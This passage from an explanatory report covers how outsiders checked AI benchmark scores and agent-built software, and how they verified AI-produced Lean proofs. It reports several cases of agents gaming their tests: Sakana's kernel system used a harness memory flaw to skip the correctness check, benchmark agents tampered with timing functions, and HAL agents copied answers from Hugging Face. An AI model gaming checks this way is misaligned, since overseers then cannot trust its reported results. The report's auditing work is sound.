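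The study and LMArena also disagreed about who could test models privately. The study called private testing an unstated policy for preferred companies, while LMArena said that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. LMArena promised to state this explicitly. It also said it would mark a released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. It did not agree to publish every variant's score, which was the study's first recommendation. Willison had already complained that LMArena's initial reply did not address developers quietly discarding their lower scores.

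In one of the study's experiments, the team increased the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70 percent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result may not apply to the Arena itself. The result still shows how much training on similar questions can raise a model's score, even when the test questions are not in the training data.

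### Publishing a test makes it trainable

Keeping a test secret prevents models from training on its questions, but Angulo and colleagues distinguish four other ways a model can get an answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. Its training data may include the published case reports behind a private medical test, the outcome of an event it is asked to predict, or so many similar problems that it recognizes the pattern. An agent may also find the answer during the test, as some did in SWE-bench's Git history. Two independent readers checked 41 model reports and evaluation papers and found none that addressed all five problems.

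Keeping a test private also prevents outsiders from auditing it. Auditors found SWE-bench's flaws because they could read the tasks and run the harness. The owner of a private test has to find such errors alone, and a developer who suspects that a question is wrong can't show anyone. Readers of the GSM1k paper could see 50 sample problems and had to trust Scale about the other 1,155.

People who rely on a private test also have to trust that its owner is impartial. The Decoder notes that Meta hired Scale's chief executive in June 2025 as part of a $14 billion deal. The deal came a year after the GSM1k paper, so it can't have influenced those results, but anyone relying on Scale's private tests of Meta's models now has a reason to ask how Scale handles the conflict of interest. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) classes both Scale's leaderboards and Chatbot Arena as private evaluation because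 each hides part of the process from the public.

A private test may not stay private, because its owner must send the questions to the developer's computers if the model runs only there. Scale assumed that developers don't normally train on questions sent this way, but it held back some extra problems in case they did.

Several designs give up part of the secrecy or part of the scrutiny:

- Delayed release: Scale committed to publishing all of GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95 percent. Outsiders can then check the questions, but only after people have used the scores.
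- Constant replacement: SWE-rebench publishes its tasks and keeps adding new ones. Anyone can inspect a task, but automatic screening lets more bad tasks through than human reviewers would.
- A public generator: Wu's team published the method that produces its arithmetic problems, so outsiders can check it and generate problems that no model has seen. This works only where a program can compute the answer, and a model can still learn the general pattern.

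Benchmark makers could also write one pool of questions, publish a random half and keep the rest private. Auditors could look for errors in the public half, and because the split was random, the error rate there would be a fair estimate for the private half. If a model scored much higher on the public half, outsiders could tell it had trained on those questions without having to build a lookalike test and show that it was equally hard. If OpenAI had done this with GSM8k in 2021, Scale would have had little need to commission GSM1k. The comparison would still fail if the private questions leaked as well, because both scores would then rise.

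## Agent results tested by outsiders

When a developer announces that AI agents have written a program, outsiders can start checking the claim by running the program. This is simpler than checking a benchmark score, which may require working out what a model saw in training. Three announcements of agent-written programs in 2025 and 2026 drew large audiences, and each time outsiders reported a fault within about two days.

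| | Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer | Cursor's browser | Anthropic's C compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 20 February 2025 | 14 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 |
| Main claim | Speedups of 10 to 100 times for common AI operations | Agents spent a week "building a web browser from scratch" | Agents wrote a compiler that can build Linux |
| Released | A paper and more than 17,000 generated programs | Over a million lines of code, without build instructions | The code, its full history and a list of weaknesses |
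| First fault reported | Slowdowns instead of speedups, within about a day | Code that didn't compile, within two days | Failure on the simplest example, within hours |
| What followed | Correction, apology and, in September, a revised paper | Build instructions and a version that ran, within about five days | The report was still open three days later |

### Sakana's GPU kernels

Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic in modern AI by running small programs called kernels. PyTorch, a popular AI software library, includes ready-made kernels for common operations. The Japanese company Sakana AI built a system to write faster ones. Language models translate a PyTorch operation into CUDA, Nvidia's framework for programming GPUs, and then improve the result by trial and error. In each round they propose four new versions, which a harness tests for correctness and speed. The models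 receive some of the best versions so far before they try again. Sakana put the cost at about $15 per kernel.

Sakana said that its kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times as fast, as Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports a far smaller median speedup of 1.34 times on the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a benchmark for GPU kernels. Sakana's headline claim was based on the extreme results, which are likely to include any kernel that exploits a flaw in the speed test.

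Within about a day, readers who ran the released code measured a slowdown where Sakana had reported a speedup. Lange and colleagues credit the Twitter user main_horse with helping to find the reason. The system had found a flaw in the harness's memory handling that some kernels used to avoid the correctness check.

*Kevin* (2025), a paper about training a model to write kernels, describes a bug of this kind in KernelBench's harness. The harness ran PyTorch's version first, which left the correct answers in memory. The new kernel's output was then assigned the same block of memory. If a task required 1,000 numbers and the kernel computed only 100 of them, the other 900 would still be there from PyTorch's run, and the kernel would pass. The *Kevin* team fixed this by running the new kernel first.

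Sakana had reason to expect a problem like the one outsiders found. Halfacree's original article, written before their finding, mentions that the company had thrown out some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. The paper also notes that METR had filtered KernelBench to remove trivial or abnormal tasks. Lange and colleagues kept all the tasks to compare their results with KernelBench's, and relied on their own checks of the top kernels.

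The amended paper reported that the exploit had worked in a small percentage of cases. In a public statement, which Halfacree added to the article on 24 February, the company said that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, promised a revised paper and apologized to readers. On the same day, the newsletter Import AI (2025) described the exploit alongside the results.

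Later tests showed that the problem went well beyond a few kernels. *EvoEngineer* (2025), a paper on a competing method, includes a retest of Sakana's released kernels on KernelBench's 100 simplest tasks. Sakana had reported that the median kernel ran at 1.13 times PyTorch's speed and that 63 kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch. The *EvoEngineer* team measured a median of 0.82 times, which is slower than PyTorch, and found 22 kernels that were at least as fast. The team warns that the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because Sakana's came from a script Sakana had not published. The team also used an older version of PyTorch.

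The same team then rebuilt Sakana's system from its published description, with the loophole closed. This time the median speed was 1.10 times PyTorch's, and 49 kernels beat PyTorch. The method seems to work, though modestly. Newer language models may have helped, since the team used them elsewhere in its own paper.

In September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published Sakana's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran an updated system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times across all 200, but 1.49 times after excluding the tasks that kernels could exploit. Some kernels had shown fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. The team also released a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel on several kinds of input. Sakana AI's page of the same title, at the address of the original announcement, now shows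 only the new abstract, which doesn't mention the company's earlier claim of 10 to 100 times.

Sakana's archive of kernels stayed online, and other researchers still use its figures. In March 2026, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* compared its own kernels with Sakana's because its researchers knew of no other large public archive with comparable results. They used a language model to screen out kernels that gamed the test, then accepted Sakana's reported speedups for the rest without running them. The screening could catch recognizable cheating, but not errors in how Sakana measured the remaining kernels.

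For its own kernels, the team added a check that outsiders could apply to almost any speed claim. The team calculated the shortest time in which the hardware could physically do the work, and rejected any kernel that appeared to finish more than 10 percent below that time.

Other agents have also exploited their tests, as Sakana's system did. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a newer kernel benchmark, rejected 589 agent submissions, or 14.5 percent, for exploits. In 6.4 percent of submissions, the agent used less precise numbers than the task required. In another 3.3 percent, it tampered with functions such as the one that reports elapsed time.

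### Cursor's browser

In its announcement, Cursor said that hundreds of agents had worked on one project, a browser, for close to a week and written more than a million lines of code. The company linked to the code and included a short video of the browser. Two days later a pseudonymous programmer, embedding-shapes (2026), reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors. The programmer then checked the last 100 saved versions and found none that compiled cleanly. GitHub's automatic build checks had also been failing, but Cursor's agents had merged their changes anyway.

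It is harder to say whether Cursor had claimed anything false. embedding-shapes concedes that the post never said the browser worked. The post said that the agents had made "meaningful progress" and that "building a browser from scratch is extremely difficult", and compiler errors cannot refute either statement. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, was more specific on X, writing that the browser "kind of works". His post had more than six million views (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*). Outsiders could test Truell's claim, at least roughly, and the published code failed.

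By 19 January Cursor had added build instructions. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed them on a Mac and got a working browser. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Willison's own site was legible, though a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once. Willison took such glitches as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine, and was very surprised that AI could do this so soon. An engineer at Cursor told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

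Both testers were probably right about the version they tried. Hundreds of agents were changing the code at once, so 100 saved versions may cover only a short time, and an earlier version could have compiled. But Cursor did not say which version appeared in its video, so outsiders couldn't repeat the demonstration. Willison's success a few days later doesn't establish what state the browser was in on 14 January or how much Cursor had fixed since. Cursor could have avoided most of the dispute by naming one version that worked and listing the commands to build it.

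### Anthropic's C compiler

Anthropic's release was easier to test because it came with its full history and Carlini's list of weaknesses, and because GCC is an obvious standard of comparison for compilers.

Within hours, a user reported the first fault, a small one. The compiler failed on the example in its own instructions, a program that prints "Hello world", because on a fresh installation of Fedora or Ubuntu, two versions of Linux, it did not look in the right folders for two standard files. The report attracted more than 200 comments, including jokes about job security, according to harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026).

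That article, published three days after the release, also compares the AI-written compiler with GCC on two identical machines. The AI-written compiler translated all 2,844 C files in one configuration of Linux without an error. But the next step, in which a linker joins the translated files into one program, failed with 40,784 errors, so the build did not produce a version of Linux that could be started.

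This doesn't quite refute Carlini's claim that the compiler can build a bootable Linux. Carlini had warned that its assembler and linker were still buggy, and had used GCC's instead for the demonstration video. The two builds may also have used different Linux configurations. But harshanu.space traced the errors to faulty references in the compiled files, which a better linker might not have fixed. As with the browser, the exact settings used for the demonstration would have made the claim easier to check.

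The other test used SQLite, a widely used database program. The version built with the new compiler answered every query correctly and passed all five crash tests. However, it took two hours and six minutes to run a set of 42 database operations, 737 times as long as the 10.3 seconds needed by a version that GCC had compiled without optimizations.

One operation, a search for rows in one table that don't appear in another, took 7,432 seconds, about 98 percent of this time. Without it, the new version would have been roughly 15 times slower than GCC's. harshanu.space attributes the slow query to inefficient code, which makes each step perhaps 8 to 12 times slower, repeated over a billion steps. But repetition wouldn't widen the ratio if both versions ran the same steps, and GCC's version finished the query in 0.047 seconds, far too short for a billion steps. It must have used a shortcut that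 the other version didn't, so the new compiler may have mistranslated part of SQLite in a way that left the answers correct. The published results are detailed enough for any reader to notice this.

*Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article from Chips and Cheese, contains a broader set of real measurements. It ran eight programs from SPEC CPU2017, a standard set for comparing processors, on three recent processors. On average, programs built with the new compiler performed somewhat more than 70 percent worse than those built with GCC, so they took over three times as long to run. One program crashed consistently on an Arm processor. The factor of 737 is thus a poor guide to how the compiler usually performs, but both comparisons support Carlini's own statement that its output is less efficient than GCC's.

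In *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner (2026) read the code instead of timing it and used the project's history to follow how the agents had worked. The agents laid out the compiler's basic structure in the first major change and kept its parts working together as the program grew. Lattner compared the result to a competent textbook compiler that a strong team of undergraduates might build, and saw nothing new in it. Several design choices suggested that the agents had aimed to pass their tests rather than solve the general problem, and Lattner expected the compiler to do poorly on programs unlike those in its test suite.

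John Regehr tested that expectation most directly. His research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that generate random C programs to expose compiler errors. The worst kind is a miscompilation, in which the compiler reports no problem but the program gives a wrong answer. YARPGen determines in advance what each program should print. Csmith doesn't, so testers compile the same program in two ways and check whether the outputs differ.

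Someone had already posted a small trial on GitHub in which the compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 random programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Carlini had reported a 99 percent pass rate on most of the standard test suites, but the agents had been able to practice on tests of that kind. The random programs were new to them but may also have been harder.

Regehr (2026) ran YARPGen repeatedly, cut each failing program down to a few lines and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to repair the compiler. In one case the compiler had assumed that certain numbers were below about 2.1 billion and chosen a fast division method that gives wrong results above that limit. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 new YARPGen programs and about 200,000 Csmith programs ran overnight without a miscompilation.

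Zero failures in $n$ random tests still leave room for a small failure rate $p$. The largest rate that would produce such a clean run at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 200,000 tests, that is about one program in 67,000, compared with one in seven in the earlier Csmith trial. The estimate applies only to the kinds of C program that the tools generate, and Regehr was sure that other kinds would expose more bugs.

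Lattner's prediction was therefore right about the released version, but its problems were easier to fix than they might have been. Regehr pointed out that the agents could have tied the compiler so closely to its tests that no small set of changes would have made it work in general. But Regehr considered the 11 bugs basic mistakes, of a kind the group had probably never found in GCC. The overall verdict was that many programmers couldn't write such a compiler in six months, but that for people who work on professional compilers it "isn't even a useful prototype".

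Regehr did not study the repaired code and was not interested in doing so. The repairs are in Regehr's public copy of the project, so someone who downloads Anthropic's version may not get them.

### Reading the logs of 21,730 runs

An agent's benchmark score is harder to check than a compiler, which is a single program that anyone can run again. The score summarizes many runs, and repeating them is expensive and never exact. While building a common system for testing agents, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*) found that some companies replace the model behind a product name without notice.

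The HAL leaderboard covers nine models and nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. It reports what each agent cost and how often it succeeded. It also compares scaffolds, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. Earlier published scores rarely allowed such comparisons. Only two of the nine benchmarks had scores for at least four of these models using the same scaffold.

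The team made 21,730 runs for about $40,000, a little under $2 each, and released all the logs. These contain about 2.5 billion tokens of calls to language models, far more than a person could read. The team had a language model help search the logs from four of the benchmarks, and this turned up several things that the scores had hidden:

- Some agents looked for the benchmark on Hugging Face and copied the answer instead of solving the task.
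- Agents that booked flights for simulated customers sometimes charged the wrong credit card.
- AssistantBench, a web-browsing benchmark, told agents not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, then withheld correct answers because they were not sure enough.
- One scaffold for TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark, included actual test tasks among its worked examples. The team had already paid for the runs when it found this, and it excluded the results.

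The first and last of these raise scores, and the third lowers them.

### Errors that a rerun would repeat

Few groups have opened their results to inspection as fully as HAL's team, but its leaderboard still contained three errors the team had missed. Liu (2026, *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*) found them by recalculating published figures from the logs, and also found a fourth error in τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench. Liu did the work in a few days without running any agents.

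The first error was in HAL's costs. When an agent called a model, the request passed through two layers of software that could each record the same call and its tokens, and HAL added the records together. The effect depended on the model's provider and the scaffold. Of 134 runs with logs, 70 showed exactly twice the true number of tokens and 46 showed the right number. The leaderboard listed one $74.99 run at $149.98. Because only some costs were doubled, readers could not reliably tell which agents were cheaper, and the comparison between cost and accuracy changed too. Kapoor and colleagues had removed duplicate records when they prepared the logs for their own analysis, but not when they calculated costs.

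The second error affected accuracy. In TAU-bench's airline tasks, an agent helps a simulated customer with flight reservations. The benchmark grades a run only after the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. HAL's general-purpose scaffold, Generalist, often sent a closing message and quit before either had happened. In those runs, the grader never ran and HAL recorded a failure. The grader ran on 98 percent of the runs that used Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for this benchmark, but on only 51 percent of Generalist's.

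Generalist had trailed Tool-Calling by 13 percentage points across nine models on the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database. Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and applied the benchmark's grading rule to the ungraded runs. Generalist's accuracy rose from 30 to 43 percent, and the gap disappeared.

Generalist's score of 43 percent overstates how many of the customers' problems it solved. Most of the gain came from tasks in which the correct response leaves the database unchanged, and the benchmark passes an agent on those even if it does nothing. On tasks that require a change, accuracy rose only from 28 to 33 percent. Liu acknowledges this and notes that the benchmark had given Tool-Calling the same credit for doing nothing, so the regrade makes the comparison fair. Generalist still came out behind for seven of the nine models.

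Liu suggests that leaderboards print each score with the share of runs they graded. A reader who saw "30 percent, with 51 percent graded" would know that the full result could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent.

The third error was in the logs. TAU-bench's grader checks whether an agent has left the database in the right state by carrying out the correct actions and comparing the results. It did this through the same software that recorded the agent's actions, so the grader's actions were added to the agent's record. Liu found them in 68 percent of 2,334 airline records. In 58 cases the agent had used no tools, but its record showed the complete correct solution. Anyone who used these records to study how agents behave or to train a new model was partly using the grader's actions. Removing the grader's actions from the end of each record isn't enough, because in some records they are in the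 middle.

The error in τ²-bench occurs when someone regrades old runs. The benchmark's maintainers sometimes correct the grading code, and they provide a command that applies the new code to saved runs. In some telecom tasks, the agent works alone and also operates the customer's tools. The command identifies these runs by the agent's name, but four published files used a slightly different name. For those files, the command rebuilt the test without the customer's tools, so the replayed actions that needed them failed. The command printed warnings but still produced a score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 percentage points, one of them from 99 to 17 percent.

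Even a correct change to a benchmark can alter its rankings. τ²-bench's maintainers announced a fix to the grading of its banking tasks, and the fix moved Google's gemini-3-flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

Repeating HAL's runs with the same software would have cost another $40,000 and reproduced the same errors, which were doubled costs and skipped grades. Matching results would then have made the wrong figures look more trustworthy. Liu could find the errors because the logs were detailed enough to calculate each figure in a second way.

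Liu's first attempt looked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record, so it misclassified 73 graded runs as ungraded. Liu publicly corrected this in early November. HAL's maintainers had already reproduced all three of its errors from their own files and put warnings on the leaderboard, about five weeks after Liu's report of 3 September.

Liu expects similar errors to be common because most agent leaderboards combine grading, logging and old results in much the same way. Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are, but these two are among the more carefully maintained. Liu also cites an audit of 50 code repositories, none of which reported failed or skipped runs.

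### Why some checks took hours and others months

As with SWE-bench, people quickly noticed faults that stopped their work. Sakana's slowdowns were also easy to recognize because they contradicted its claim. HAL's errors neither stopped anyone's work nor contradicted a claim, and $149.98 looks plausible as the price of a run. Liu reported the errors eleven months after HAL's paper appeared in October 2025.

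Checking also takes much less work with a trusted reference. Sakana's readers could compare its results with PyTorch's for both correctness and speed, and people testing the compiler could do the same with GCC. Regehr already had tools that had found hundreds of bugs in other compilers. Nobody had an existing reference for HAL's costs or grades, so Liu had to learn how several pieces of software worked together before calculating one.

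Sakana didn't publish its testing script, and Cursor didn't identify a version that worked. Anthropic published the most, and outsiders learned the most about its compiler, including where it did well.

Large audiences found the obvious faults first. The best evidence on how often the compiler was wrong came almost four weeks after the release, from one specialist who became curious only after seeing someone else's results.

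Famous launches like these are unrepresentative, so the speed of these checks does not indicate how long the same mistakes would go unnoticed in code that a small company puts online unannounced.

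## Computer-checked proofs

Regehr could not establish from hundreds of thousands of random programs that the repaired compiler was free of bugs, because each test covers only one case. But a computer checks every step of a proof written in Lean, so outsiders could settle within about a day whether Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct.

### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians usually leave out steps that an expert reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, and a computer checks each one against the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

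Suppose Lean's library has a proof that no even number above 2 is prime, and someone wants to prove that 10 isn't prime. They cite the library's theorem and supply proofs that 10 is even and that 10 is greater than 2. Lean's kernel, a small program that decides whether a proof is accepted, then confirms that the theorem requires exactly these facts and that its conclusion is exactly the claim. A long proof consists of a huge number of such steps.

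Other parts of Lean help authors find the steps of a proof, and AI models can write those steps too. Neither has to be reliable, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. The faulty DeepSeek proofs were accepted because of a bug outside the kernel, so careful reviewers run a finished proof through the kernel again.

Formalizing a proof used to take a lot of work. According to Hales, formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can formalize their own results.

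### What people still have to check

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who runs the blog Xena, lists four questions to ask about a Lean proof in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Does the formal statement match the theorem as mathematicians understand it? Does the code compile? Does the code prove that statement? Does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

To show how the first can go wrong, Buzzard wrote a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$, $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false.

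That mistake would be found quickly, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a slip required $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a very short proof. An author can also declare any claim an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Someone who declares the Riemann hypothesis an axiom can then "prove" it in one line, so checkers have Lean list every axiom that a theorem depends on.

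Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. In about 38 of them, the code leaves out the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the headline result, but a reader who sees Lean code beside a paper could easily assume that it does. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code.

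Sometimes the statement itself is too long to read comfortably. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalog of the building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-written library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is good evidence against errors that would make the statement false, but weaker evidence against errors that would make it too easy to prove.

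### Who checked the Riemann hypothesis proof

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The version in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, covers every complex number $s$:

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns the zeta function a value at 1, where it is normally undefined, and the condition $s \ne 1$ excludes that point. Sixteen months before Alpöge's proof appeared, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the project that produced this statement. Experts therefore had time to vet the statement, and Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit the proof.

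*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that two of the 175,187 files in Alpöge's code contain the whole claim. One defines the statements, and the other proves them by citing theorems from the rest. The five main theorems include the same hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) contains a timed record of the first day. By 16:43 UTC on 20 November, all the files had compiled without errors. The five theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also compared 8,322 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies. This ruled out a doctored library, in which the hypothesis would look the same but "zeta" would mean something simpler.

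Sutherland then ran the proof through Lean's kernel again and through three checkers that other people had written. The checker nanoda took 28 minutes, and con-leche took just over three. The third, lean4lean, stopped on five files because they exceeded its default limit on steps, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two checkers couldn't process the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. Sutherland published these failures too, and explained why they were not rejections.

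| Who | Date of result | What they ran | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutherland, MIT | 20 November | Compilation, list of axioms, Lean's kernel, three other checkers, comparison of statements | All five theorems |
| Lean and Mathlib communities | 21 November | Dozens of compilations, two comparisons of statements, several checkers | The Riemann hypothesis only |
| Rubinstein, University of Waterloo | 21 November | Search of the source for hidden assumptions, compilation, list of axioms, Lean's kernel, nanoda | All five theorems |
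| Rubinstein | 26 November | Compilation, list of axioms, comparison of statements, six kernels | All five theorems, in the 76,000-line version |

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced the second of these results and declared "full confidence" in the proof. The volunteers had put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. The dozens of people who compiled the code all produced the same exported proof, which shows that they were checking the same thing.

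*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) covers both versions. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted the second version on 25 November. It proves the same five theorems in less than a two-hundredth of the length. Rubinstein's checks passed the next day, but they ran without the sealed environment that normally keeps malicious code in a proof from interfering, because the university's computers didn't allow it. Sutherland ran the checks in that environment and got the same result.

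Several checkers were needed because kernels also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike in bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI told to prove a theorem might exploit a kernel bug instead, and an exploit could easily hide in 17 million lines that nobody reads. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked, but he still built con-leche, which has a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can never accept a false statement. He had just finished it when Alpöge's proof appeared.

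Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, which is built on the same family of models that had helped find the proof. Claude's own opinion on whether the proof was right would therefore have been little evidence. But they used Claude to run other people's checkers, and both published what anyone would need to repeat the runs.

None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge released no readable paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres. Rubinstein is writing a guide with the help of AI. The 265-page draft of 22 November still makes thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove, so readers have to rely on the Lean code for those.

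### What the Yang–Mills committee found

In late October 2026 OpenAI announced a Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use the theory to describe the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Its predictions agree with experiment, but nobody had shown that its equations define a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions.

OpenAI gave the material to five outside experts, who kept it private while they worked. David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, chaired the committee. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the problem. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

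They accepted the proof, but on 25 November they described two shortcomings. The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak". Every step was valid, but the theorem did not establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. Mathlib had no vetted statement to compare the theorem with, which is probably much of the reason this check took weeks and the one for the Riemann hypothesis took a day.

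The other shortcoming was that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which its construction rests. A proof checker could not have detected this. In an ordinary paper, a citation often replaces part of the argument, so omitting it leaves a gap that a referee may spot. In Lean, the author can prove the borrowed result from scratch, and the kernel has no information about who thought of it first, so only someone who knows the literature would notice the missing credit.

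The committee's secrecy caused considerable controversy. Douglas and colleagues argued that a short, fixed delay lets a group like theirs publish a proof together with an account of what it establishes. Their experience supports this, because the early version could have misled people who saw only that Lean had accepted it. But while the material was private, other experts could not look for the same weakness or recognize their own uncredited work. The committee conceded that the wider physics community should set the policy. On 25 November, it released everything it still held, marked as unassessed and with the known problems listed.

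### Why the Riemann proof took only a day

The proof was easy to check. Sutherland posted the exported proof with instructions, and con-leche can process it in under four minutes on a computer with 64 processor threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory. Some large proofs are harder to check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its code for Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 500 gigabytes.

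The Riemann hypothesis was also famous, and OpenAI's October release shows how much that matters. Hundreds of results in the release came with Lean code that outsiders could test in the same way, but five weeks later Buzzard wrote that nobody had systematically done so, although he had no reason to think the tests would fail. Fame may not explain the whole difference, since someone has to read each of those statements separately, while the Riemann hypothesis involved only one statement, which experts already trusted.

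Fame and ease of checking would not have been enough without a decisive test. Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, so experts have good reason to ignore them. On the day Alpöge's proof came out, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written by hand in ordinary prose. According to Torres, readers using AI reported problems in it within hours. When a proof is in prose, people have to decide whether each reported problem is real and whether the author can repair it. Even if nobody had reported any problems, the draft would have needed months of expert reading.

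Benchmarks such as SWE-bench are famous but lack a decisive test. SWE-bench uses tests as a proxy for whether a bug is fixed, much as a formal statement is a proxy for a theorem, but wrong patches can pass those tests. Rerunning a leaderboard is also expensive.

Software often takes few resources to run, and a decisive test is possible in principle. Con-leche is itself a program with a proof that it never accepts a false proof, but that requirement is unusually clear. To prove a web browser correct, someone would first have to specify exactly what it should do with every page on the internet, and errors in that specification would be as hard to spot as errors in a long formal statement.

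Safety claims attract plenty of attention, but there is usually no easy way to check them and no decisive test. For example, nobody has formally defined the "strong covert capabilities" discussed in Anthropic's risk report.

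## When a finding is acted on and when it is ignored

Premise 4, that an artifact's makers will correct errors that come to light, was fairly accurate for HAL. HAL's maintainers confirmed Liu's findings and posted warnings within about five weeks. In 2026 outsiders also reported faults in three newer benchmarks for coding agents, with very different results.

| | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | DeepSWE |
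|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 731 public tasks | 89 tasks | 113 tasks |
| Faults | About 30 percent of tasks broken | 28 tasks in need of repair | 4 reference answers that failed their own tests |
| What followed | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July | The maintainers repaired all 28 in May | The maintainers issued a revised version in June |

### A recommendation and a warning a day apart

Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) presented the benchmark as much harder than SWE-bench and built to capture "realistic, complex, enterprise-level problems". Scale AI says it searched projects for pairs of consecutive commits in which the second fixed a bug or added a feature and made a failing test pass. People then wrote a description of each problem and a list of requirements. If a test expects a function with a particular name, the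 list can give that name, which could prevent one kind of unfair test that had plagued SWE-bench.

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro because Pro seemed less contaminated. The probe that had elicited benchmark answers from three companies' models found fewer and milder cases of contamination on Pro, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch verbatim. OpenAI conceded that Pro "is not perfect", but gave no figures on whether Pro's tests were fair.

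The next day Jonathan Gabor published an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, done with Claude's help, and urged people not to switch. Gabor thought Pro was much worse than Verified. Many tests barely checked the feature the task asked for. One task was to let users of a web forum register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests still supplied an address. Gabor guessed that Scale had collected any commit that changed a test file, even if the change had nothing to do with the new behavior.

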